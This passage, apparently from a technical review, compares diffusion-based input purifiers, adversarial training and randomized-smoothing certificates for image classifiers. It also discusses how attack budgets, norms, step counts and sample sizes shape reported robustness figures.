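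Liu and Wei's results complicate the explanation. They used FID, a standard measure of realism, to compare the distributions of purified and clean images. Across different diffusion purifiers and noise levels, a closer match did not consistently mean more robustness. Räber and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by varying realism within a single model. Realism may therefore help when everything else stays the same, but still be a poor way to rank different purifiers.

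### One attack against many purifiers

Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, run two linked diffusion processes, partly to make adaptive attacks require more computation. They also train a purifier to overshoot, moving an attacked image past the clean original to a point where the classifier is more certain of the true label. Overshooting by one step raised one purifier's accuracy under the BPDA attack from 47.37% to 56.34%.

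A purifier that takes a lot of compute to attack offers little protection if an attacker can work on one that takes less and reuse the result. Wang and colleagues tested this in July 2026. They used PGD with EOT to compute attacks through a DDIM purifier with only three denoising steps, then ran the same attacked images through eight other purifiers. All of them fed the same naturally trained ResNet-50. The test used 500 ImageNet-type photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

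| Target | Attack on the bare classifier | Attack through the DDIM purifier |
|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The figures are error rates, and they include images that the system gets wrong without any attack (4.8% for DiffPure and 13.0% for the mean filter). The published average of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier. The average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%.

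An attack took 2.3 minutes per image. Its success depended heavily on the choice of surrogate purifier, and attacks computed through a mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. To explain this, Wang and colleagues mapped which pixels still affect each purifier's output. The maps overlapped for every pair of purifiers, but many more pixels affected the output of the weak filters. An attack computed through a weak filter therefore relies partly on changes that a diffusion purifier will remove.

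The attacker in this test has the exact classifier but doesn't know the purifier. That is realistic if a company puts a secret purifier in front of a public network, but less so if it keeps both private. It also makes the results harder to compare with those for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues found that attacks transferred between four adversarially trained classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average, but those attacks were made on one classifier and tested on another.

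### Training the purifier on attacks

A developer can also apply adversarial training to the purifier and leave the classifier unchanged. AToP, a method from 2024, fine-tunes a purifier so that the classifier labels the purifier's output correctly. Dou and colleagues adopted the idea and report results with and without this fine-tuning, again at 8/255 and using PGD with EOT.

| Dataset | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
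|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.03% | 93.11% | 50.57% | 62.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.03% | 69.87% | 24.39% | 29.91% |
| SVHN | 94.91% | 95.39% | 46.57% | 55.90% |

Fine-tuning the purifier raises robust accuracy by 5 to 12 points and hardly changes clean accuracy, which is a better trade-off than adversarial training usually gives a classifier. But the developer has to do this extra training, and the purifier is no longer a general tool trained without a particular classifier or task in mind.

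The results in this section don't test a diffusion purifier placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Earlier results are discouraging. The learned denoisers that Zhou and colleagues tested made such classifiers much weaker, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues found no gain for any of the five robust classifiers in their re-tests.

Diffusion purifiers might behave differently from Zhou and colleagues' denoiser, which amplified the attack. Diffusion with fixed random draws shrinks the differences between nearby images to about a quarter of their size, so the classifier should have less to resist. However, it also changes some pixel values by ten times the usual attack budget, even though the result looks natural. An adversarially trained classifier would probably have to learn from purified images first, and the attacks used in that training would have to pass through the purifier.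 Weak training attacks undermined thermometer encoding and ME-Net, and strong attacks through a diffusion model take a lot of computation.

### Against the best adversarially trained classifiers

Purifiers still provide less robustness than adversarial training on the standard benchmarks. The table compares them with the best RobustBench entries that Bunzel listed in 2026. It leaves out PurSAMERE because PurSAMERE's tests used only BPDA.

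| System | Dataset and budget | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.11% | 62.13% |
| Best adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| DiffPure | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.48% | 38.71% |
| NADD | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.23% | 44.23% |
| Best adversarially trained | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Adversarially trained classifiers have higher robust accuracy than purifiers, by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. They are also slightly more accurate on clean images, where purifiers were expected to have the advantage.

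The papers on NADD and AMRM-Pure both claim that their purifiers beat adversarial training. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy under attack for NADD on ImageNet, which they call a record, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained classifier in their comparison. Dou and colleagues report 75.83% for AMRM-Pure and 63.35% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture. Both of their figures come from AutoAttack, which works poorly on these purifiers. Under PGD with EOT, AMRM-Pure's accuracy is 62.13%, so its lead disappears. NADD's ImageNet figure also comes from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack but 59.52% under PGD with EOT.

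Purifiers also make every classification slower. On one H100, a fast data-centre processor, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet photograph for DiffPure and 46.98 seconds for a version by Lee and Kim that purifies the image eight times. NADD needs 1.08 seconds. An adversarially trained classifier needs one ordinary pass through the network, because the extra computation happens during training.

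The best argument for purifiers is that they don't depend on a particular kind of attack. An adversarially trained classifier may do badly against perturbations it never saw in training. Nie and colleagues report that DiffPure beat such classifiers by up to 36 points on unfamiliar attacks, but that figure comes from the original evaluation, which overstated DiffPure's robustness elsewhere. Li and colleagues used stronger attacks and still found ADBM much more robust than adversarial training against unfamiliar perturbations, with 63.3% accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 1.

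This independence is limited because NADD's best settings differ between L2 and L-infinity attacks, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Someone who tunes a purifier therefore still has to guess what the attacker will do. But for a developer who can't retrain the classifier, even 45 to 60% accuracy under attack is a large improvement on the near-zero accuracy of a naturally trained network.

Several groups have used diffusion models to generate extra images for adversarial training instead of to purify inputs. The classifier with 63.35% robust accuracy in Dou and colleagues' comparison was trained on a million additional images. It matches the robust accuracy of their best purifier under the strongest attack reported for that purifier. It also has 91.12% clean accuracy and doesn't require running a purifier.

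## Which combinations can be proved robust?

Every robustness figure for a purifier in the previous section is an upper estimate, which a better attack could lower. Randomized smoothing uses similar components but gives a lower bound on robustness. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, no small change to the image can change the result.

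### How a vote becomes a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far the guarantee extends. Let F be the base classifier and η Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[ F(x + η) = c ]

Suppose F gives the most common class to a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up to a share p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance R of x, where

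R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. With only two classes, the proof goes like this:

1. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is small compared with σ.
2. Many different classifiers would give class A to a share p_A of the old cloud. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the one that loses the most votes in the shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ.
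3. That worst classifier still gives class A to a share Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ) of the new cloud.
4. This share is more than half whenever ‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is R when p_B = 1 − p_A.

Step 2 allows for the worst possible classifier, so F can be any classifier, including a network with another preprocessor in front of it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

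Smoothing doesn't improve every classifier. If there are two classes and the boundary is flat, the smoothed classifier is identical to the original. This fits the one-number model of Gao and colleagues, where a majority vote reproduced the undefended classifier. Any gain has to come from averaging out irregularities in the boundaries of neural networks.

### One certificate, with its sampling error

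Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to count its votes. They then replace p_A with a lower confidence limit, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, and assume that all the other votes go to a single runner-up.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". If p_A were exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.5 × 1.282 = 0.641. The lower confidence limit on p_A is 0.897, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.632. With 900 of 1,000 copies labelled "cat", the limit would be about 0.867 and the radius 0.56.

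Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. At σ = 0.5, the largest possible certified radius is about 1.9. Certifying robustness to large changes therefore requires heavy noise, which hides the object in the picture.

### Three base classifiers under the same noise

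An ordinary classifier cannot reliably classify images with this much noise. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a naturally trained ImageNet network without changing it and certified only 4% of images at a radius of 0.5. There are three main remedies.

Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy images. This is natural retraining with a random preprocessor.

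Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, add adversarial training. For each training image they search for the change that most damages the smoothed classifier:

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of −log( E over η [ F_y(x + δ + η) ] )

Here F_y is the probability the network gives to the true label. They then train on noisy copies of the attacked image. The usual EOT attack would average the losses, which puts the logarithm inside the expectation. Cohen and colleagues had found that version ineffective. Standard adversarial training of the base classifier also gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

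The third remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser D in front of it, so each vote is F(D(x + η)). Salman, Sun and colleagues train D so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose distribution the defender chose, and doesn't have to find or undo the attack.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) use a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. They pick the point in its noise schedule where (1 − α)/α = σ², scale the noisy image by √α to match, and denoise it in a single step.

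The tables show certified accuracy at several L2 radii, with the clean accuracy of the same system in brackets. Each figure is the best result over three noise levels (σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1).

| Base classifier on CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 61% (75%) | 43% (75%) | 32% (65%) | 22% (66%) |
| Adversarially trained under noise | 67.4% (75.6%) | 57.6% (75.6%) | 47.8% (74.8%) | 38.3% (57.4%) |
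| Natural, custom denoiser | 56% (72%) | 41% (62%) | 28% (62%) | 19% (44%) |
| Natural with extra data, diffusion denoiser | 76.7% (88.1%) | 63.0% (88.1%) | 45.3% (88.1%) | 32.1% (77.0%) |
| Natural without extra data, diffusion denoiser | 70.6% (83.8%) | 55.7% (83.8%) | 40.0% (83.8%) | 26.1% (65.8%) |
| The same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 76.7% (85.9%) | 63.8% (85.9%) | 49.5% (85.9%) | 36.4% (74.5%) |

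| Base classifier on ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 49% (67%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| Adversarially trained under noise | 56% (65%) | 37% (54%) | 27% (40%) | 20% (40%) |
| Natural, custom denoiser | 33% (60%) | 6% (38%) | not reported | not reported |
| Natural with extra data, diffusion denoiser | 71.1% (82.8%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

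On ImageNet, the natural classifier behind a diffusion denoiser has a certified accuracy 15 percentage points higher than the adversarially trained one at a radius of 0.5, but 7 points lower at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suggest that at high noise the diffusion model generates details that belong to another class.

Part of the diffusion method's lead at small radii comes from better classifiers, because Carlini and colleagues used large modern networks pretrained on extra images. With a network trained only on CIFAR-10, the method does better than adversarial training at 0.25 but worse at every larger radius. When Salman, Yang and colleagues also used extra data, they certified 74.9% at 0.25 and 63.4% at 0.5, close to the diffusion method's 76.7% and 63.0%. The diffusion method has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy.

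Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images makes up most of the difference at larger radii. Retraining also helped with other preprocessors, but here it improves proved robustness.

Diffusion models beat custom denoisers partly because they train on many noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a pretrained classifier correctly classified 60.1% of images after a denoiser trained only at that level had processed them, and 72.3% after a standard diffusion model had. Denoising in many random steps produced images that were sharper but less faithful to the originals than denoising in a single step. A deterministic sampler did better than either, raising one network's accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy.

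### Why a better attack cannot lower these figures

A certified radius, unlike DiffPure's robustness figure, depends only on vote counts. Calculating it requires no gradients, so the result is valid even if the denoiser obscures them. The guarantee holds against an attacker with full knowledge of the system and unlimited computation.

Salman, Yang and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifiers with only one or two attack steps. A weak training attack was the problem with thermometer encoding and ME-Net. Here it could produce a worse classifier with a smaller certificate, but the certificate would still be valid.

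Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling. It also applies only to the ideal vote over all possible noise, whereas a working system uses a limited number of noisy copies of the image and declines to answer when the vote is close. An attacker can make the system decline by pushing an image towards a tie, even inside the certified radius. On unattacked ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' system declined to answer 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

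Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier gets 97.9% of ordinary images right by itself, but 88.1% when smoothed at σ = 0.25, 77.0% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

Certifying an image also takes far more computation than classifying it. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a 2018 graphics card, but only 0.15 seconds to make a prediction from 100 noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second on a data-centre processor, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

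### Newer certificates

*DiffSmooth* (2023) studies a diffusion purifier in front of a robustly trained classifier, a combination that empirical tests of purifiers had mostly left out. It reports higher certified robustness than eight earlier methods.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use adversarial training differently. If the diffusion model estimates the noise η as η̂, in units where its standard deviation is 1, the denoised image is

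x̂ = x + √((1 − α)/α) · (η − η̂)

The estimation error therefore ends up in the image, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues use steps similar to PGD to search for the noise that makes the classifier's loss largest after denoising, then train the classifier on the results. This training perturbs the noise rather than the image. They report the best L2 certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. So adversarial training can complement a purifier when it targets the purifier's mistakes.

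Other work changes the denoising or the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves a robustness guarantee for a denoiser that works in many steps and adapts to the input, and reports better certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between images.

Claims of a new record depend on which methods a paper compares itself with. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than its baselines at every radius, including 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5. But Carlini and colleagues had already certified 38.1% at that radius in 2022, with higher clean accuracy.

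Several 2026 papers focus mainly on speed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines on ImageNet but certifies fewer images.

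Developers can also certify a network without noise by building it so that the gap between any two class scores changes by at most L for each unit of L2 change in the input. If the top score leads by m, no input change smaller than m/L can alter the label. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, this takes one pass through the network instead of thousands, but L must be known and small enough to give useful radii. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones.

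### Randomized discretization

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, sought a robustness guarantee for pixel discretization against L-infinity-bounded attacks. Their preprocessor, which needs no retraining, picks a few colours from noisy samples of the image's pixels, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, and replaces each with the nearest of those colours.

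Their bound applies to any base classifier. Let m be the probability of the correct label on the preprocessed clean image minus that of the most likely wrong label. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the preprocessor's outputs for the clean and attacked images. Then

margin under attack ≥ m − √(2D)

If D < m²/2, the correct label remains the most likely one, and a majority vote over enough runs will find it.

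The guarantee is weak for large images because D adds up over pixels. For Gaussian noise alone, with N colour values, D can be as large as Nε²/(2σ²). A 299 by 299 pixel photograph has N = 268,203. With Zhang and Liang's noise of σ = 32 grey levels, even a perfect margin of 1 guarantees robustness only if ε is below 32/√N, or 0.06 grey levels. Discretization reduces the bound on D to about a third, which raises this limit to roughly 0.1.

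They tested the defence at budgets 10 to 40 times larger. The attack took ten PGD steps. At each step, it averaged 100 gradients computed through a smooth version of the preprocessor that blends nearby colours. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet photographs from the 2017 competition.

| System | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural classifier | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Natural, Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
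| Natural, randomized discretization | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 18.4% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smooth version | 62.9% | 54.2% | 39.5% |

The preprocessor easily beats this adversarially trained classifier and greatly improves it, but the classifier is the same weak InceptionResNet-V2 that Chen and colleagues tested. On MNIST, Zhang and Liang used Mądry and colleagues' much stronger PGD-trained classifier, and randomized discretization lowered its robust accuracy.

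None of the ImageNet figures in the table has been proved, and Sitawarin and colleagues' results suggest that ten attack steps may be far too few against a random defence.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is smaller on MNIST because its images have fewer pixels. Shrinking the digits first raised certified accuracy further but lowered accuracy under attack.

### From an L2 radius to an L-infinity budget

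The number of pixels causes the same problem for randomized smoothing. An L-infinity attacker can change all d input values by ε, and that change has an L2 length of √(d · ε²) = ε√d. A certificate with L2 radius R therefore guarantees robustness only up to an L-infinity budget of R/√d. The table lists this budget for the three datasets.

| Dataset | d | √d | Usual L-infinity budget | L2 radius needed to cover it | L-infinity budget covered by an L2 radius of 0.5 |
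|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 0.33/255 |

The 71.1% certified on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 thus covers an L-infinity change of a third of a grey level, which is too small for an 8-bit image to record. Covering the usual budget of 4/255 would take a radius of 6.09. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, certifying that radius would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the range from black to white.

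Converting L2 certificates to the L-infinity norm is more useful for small images and small perturbations. Salman, Yang and colleagues used the conversion to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, more than methods designed for the L-infinity norm had managed by then. On ImageNet they certified 38.2% at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.75 is just large enough to cover the usual 8/255, but their certified accuracy at that radius is only 24%.

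Using a different noise distribution would not help much. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise distribution that guarantees L-infinity robustness for every base classifier needs a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d for nearly all pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice as d grows. However, a method that uses more information about the classifier than its vote shares might certify more, as *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) points out.

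Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two smaller ones and smooth them separately. This raises the upper limit on the certified L2 radius, but when the two smaller images are equal in size, the limit still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the dimension of the original image.

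Cohen and colleagues' partial reply is that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-pixel-wide image into a 56-pixel one and divides the noise by four. A defender could therefore use four times the noise on the larger image and certify about four times the L2 radius. But √d is also four times as large, so the L-infinity guarantee stays the same.

Methods that certify L-infinity robustness directly do better at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists several that certify about 35% of images at this budget, with clean accuracy of around 50%. Its own network, designed for L2 certificates, has 81.6% clean accuracy and certifies 70.6% of images at an L2 radius of 36/255, but its accuracy falls to 21.0% under an L-infinity attack at 8/255. The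 best adversarially trained classifiers are far more accurate under attack at that budget, but their robustness is not proved.

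## How should a robustness figure tied to an attack budget be read?

A certificate covers every attack within its budget, but most published robustness figures come from particular attacks and depend on many choices besides the budget. The choice of norm alone can change the result greatly. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been adversarially trained against L-infinity attacks. It kept 66.7% accuracy at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% at an L1 budget of 12, which lets the absolute changes to all values add up to 12.

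The table lists six limits behind a robustness figure, with an example of how much each can matter.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of the change | Randomized discretization with a natural ImageNet classifier: 56.0% at 1/255, 29.4% at 4/255 |
| Norm | The CIFAR-10 classifier above: 66.7% under L-infinity, 7.8% under L1 |
| Steps and restarts | Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier: about 4 points lower with 100 steps and 20 restarts than with 40 steps |
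| Random draws per step | Adversarially trained ME-Net: 50% with one draw, 32% with 40 |
| Attacker's knowledge | JPEG in front of a web agent: 40.0% if the attacker ignores it, 8.3% if the attack goes through it |
| Number of test images | With 512 images, chance alone can move a figure by about 4 points either way |

### One paper, two conclusions

A robustness figure tied to an attack budget leaves much room for interpretation. Two versions of a paper by Chen and colleagues on pixel discretization contain largely the same figures but reach very different conclusions. The May 2018 version, *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization*, presented the method as effective on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for both naturally and adversarially trained classifiers. By 2019 the paper was titled *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*,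 and its abstract said the method was unlikely to work beyond the simplest datasets.

The later version includes full results for k-medoids, which was dismissed in the first version. In those results, k-medoids does about as well as density estimation, or better on Fashion-MNIST. But many of the older measurements seem to be unchanged. The 2018 tests used only 1,000 images each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the later version, the density-estimation results for CIFAR-10 codebooks of up to 300 colours are still exact multiples of 0.1%, as a test on 1,000 images would produce.

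In early 2018, Athalye and colleagues had just defeated a series of preprocessors, and it was unclear whether any preprocessor could help against an attacker who knew about it. The MNIST results were enough to show that one could. The bigger change in the later version is its question, which is whether choosing codewords from the data makes discretization much better against such an attacker. Small gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore counted as failure, although similar gains had counted as success before.

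The later reading fits the figures better. With 300 codewords, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier went from 45.50% to 46.90%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a test on 1,000 images. The ImageNet claim was also weak from the start. The 2018 version reported in its main text, but not in its abstract, that the method had no effect on ImageNet for the naturally trained classifier. The later version reports a gain under a one-step attack and a slight one under a ten-step attack.

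However, the later abstract slightly understates the benefit of discretization. On photographs of traffic signs, discretization more than tripled the naturally trained classifier's robust accuracy, although adversarial training alone did far better. A caption in the later version describes a significant improvement on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for both naturally and adversarially trained classifiers, but the adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST classifier got worse. It is safer to start with the tables and their attack budgets than with the abstracts and captions.

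### Comparing results at different budgets

The ImageNet robust accuracies of the naturally and adversarially trained classifiers are not directly comparable, because the attacks differed in strength. Without a preprocessor, the naturally trained classifier has 27.5% robust accuracy against a one-step attack with a budget of one grey level, and the adversarially trained one has 5.2% against a ten-step attack with a budget of four. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that adversarial training weakened the classifier.

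Zhang and Liang attacked the same adversarially trained network and a naturally trained one on photographs from the same competition, using equal budgets and ten steps for each. At 1/255, the naturally trained classifier kept 16.0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 18.4%. At 4/255, they kept 2.3% and 5.8%. The adversarially trained classifier was more accurate at both budgets, so its apparent disadvantage came from the mismatched attacks.

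Gains measured at different budgets are no easier to compare. On CIFAR-10, 300 codewords added 3.4 points for the naturally trained classifier at 2/255 and 1.4 points for the adversarially trained one at 8/255. Subtracting these figures seems to show that the preprocessor does 2 points more for natural training. But let ρ(ε) be robust accuracy at budget ε without the preprocessor, and ρ_T(ε) the same with it. The gain is

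gain(ε) = ρ_T(ε) − ρ(ε)

At ε = 0, the gain from preprocessing is the change in clean accuracy, which is −3.7 points for the naturally trained classifier and almost zero for the adversarially trained one. At a very large budget, every attack succeeds and the gain is zero for both. Between these extremes the gain can rise and fall, so subtracting one classifier's gain at 2/255 from another's at 8/255 mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the budget.

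Some comparisons across budgets are still possible, because robust accuracy can never rise as the budget grows. The naturally trained classifier kept 4.20% accuracy at 2/255, so it can keep no more than that at 8/255. The adversarially trained classifier kept 45.50% at 8/255. If that attack was close to the best possible, the adversarially trained classifier would keep at least about as much at 2/255, and would therefore be more robust at both budgets.

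This reasoning works only when the classifier with the higher score also faced the larger budget. It doesn't apply to the ImageNet comparison, where the higher score was measured at the smaller budget. For the same reason, it can't be used to compare natural retraining on two-level CIFAR-10 images, which scored 46.44% at 2/255, with adversarial training, which scored 45.50% at 8/255.

### Accuracy as a curve

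Testing at many budgets avoids this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of the budget and plotting it. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong on image x, with d(x) = 0 for images it already gets wrong, the curve for n test images is

ρ(ε) = (1/n) × the number of images with d(x) > ε

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, so it gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. The researcher records one distance per image and counts how many exceed each budget. The attack may miss a smaller change, so the measured curve is an upper estimate of robust accuracy at every budget.

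Here is an invented example with ten images and two classifiers, with distances in grey levels.

| Classifier | d(x) for the ten images | Clean | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Average d(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 5, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 90% | 70% | 0% | 8.0 |
| B | 0, 0, 3, 6, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20 | 80% | 60% | 60% | 10.5 |

A test at the customary budget of 8 would rank A above B. At 12, A has no robustness left, while B is as accurate as it was at 8, so their curves cross somewhere between the two budgets.

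Two classifiers' robustness curves can cross any number of times. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and the second at every budget on the other. Both classifiers have perfect clean accuracy. The paper also gives an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under the L2 norm but not under L-infinity.

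The ranking changes that the theorem allows also occur in experiments. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 15 attacks on 16 models, including classifiers behind JPEG compression, bit reduction and random resizing. They found that the order of two defences could change with the attack budget or the number of attack steps, so they also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries. If one defence's accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, the second takes more work to defeat, but neither is robust. Across their tests, the most robust models were the adversarially trained ones.

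Scionis and colleagues recently ranked 30 robust classifiers using AutoAttack at ten budgets. As the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places under L2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two under L-infinity attacks. For example, at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together kept 58.9% accuracy, compared with about 70% for one trained only against L-infinity attacks. At larger L2 budgets, the classifier trained against all three attacks was more accurate.

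Changes in rank can exaggerate the problem, because many of these classifiers are nearly equal. Three of the ImageNet classifiers scored between 53.0% and 53.9% at 4/255, and each test used 1,000 images, so a different sample might also have changed their order. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair change places above the standard L-infinity budget. Someone choosing between two classifiers that differ widely at 8/255 probably doesn't need to worry about them changing places at another budget under the same norm.

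Scionis and colleagues rank classifiers without choosing a budget by using the area under each curve, which equals the average d(x). They divide this area by the average, over all images, of the largest d(x) that any classifier in the pool achieves. In the invented example, the divisor is 11.3, so classifier A scores 8.0/11.3, or 71%, and B scores 93%. The curve itself is more informative than this score, which depends on which classifiers are in the pool and counts robustness to very large changes that may not matter to the user.

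### Checking that the attack worked

A curve of accuracy against attack budget also helps find weak attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises extending the curve to budgets so large that accuracy reaches 0%. If accuracy never reaches 0%, the researchers are applying the attack incorrectly. A deterministic classifier should do no better than chance by an L-infinity budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image grey. A flat stretch at smaller budgets, as in Panda and colleagues' tests, is also a warning sign.

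Accuracy should also be plotted against the number of attack steps. It should fall as the steps increase and then level off, and a figure taken before it levels off is too high. Li and colleagues' attack on DiffPure passed this check for both steps and random draws.

When a paper has no such plot, a reader can check whether the number of steps times the step size is at least 2ε. PGD starts at a random point within the budget and may have to move up to 2ε to reach the other side. Mądry and colleagues' 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST can cover 0.4, but 2ε is 0.6. This may be one reason a longer attack with restarts found more errors.

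An attack that follows a poor gradient can still level off, as may have happened in the tests of PurSAMERE, so levelling off does not prove that an attack is good. Comparing different attacks helps, as does looking for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one.

When a paper reports several attacks, the right figure is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all of them, which can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack.

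### How many images are enough?

Attacks through a diffusion purifier take so much computation that researchers often test on a few hundred images. If a system keeps a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

NADD's 59.52% accuracy under attack, measured on 512 CIFAR-10 images, has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5952 × 0.4048 / 512), or 4.3 percentage points. Its accuracy on all such images under the same attack could plausibly be from about 55% to 64%. The table gives the margin for other sample sizes when accuracy is near 50%, where the margin is largest.

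| Test images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 60 | ±12.7 points |
| 128 | ±8.7 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

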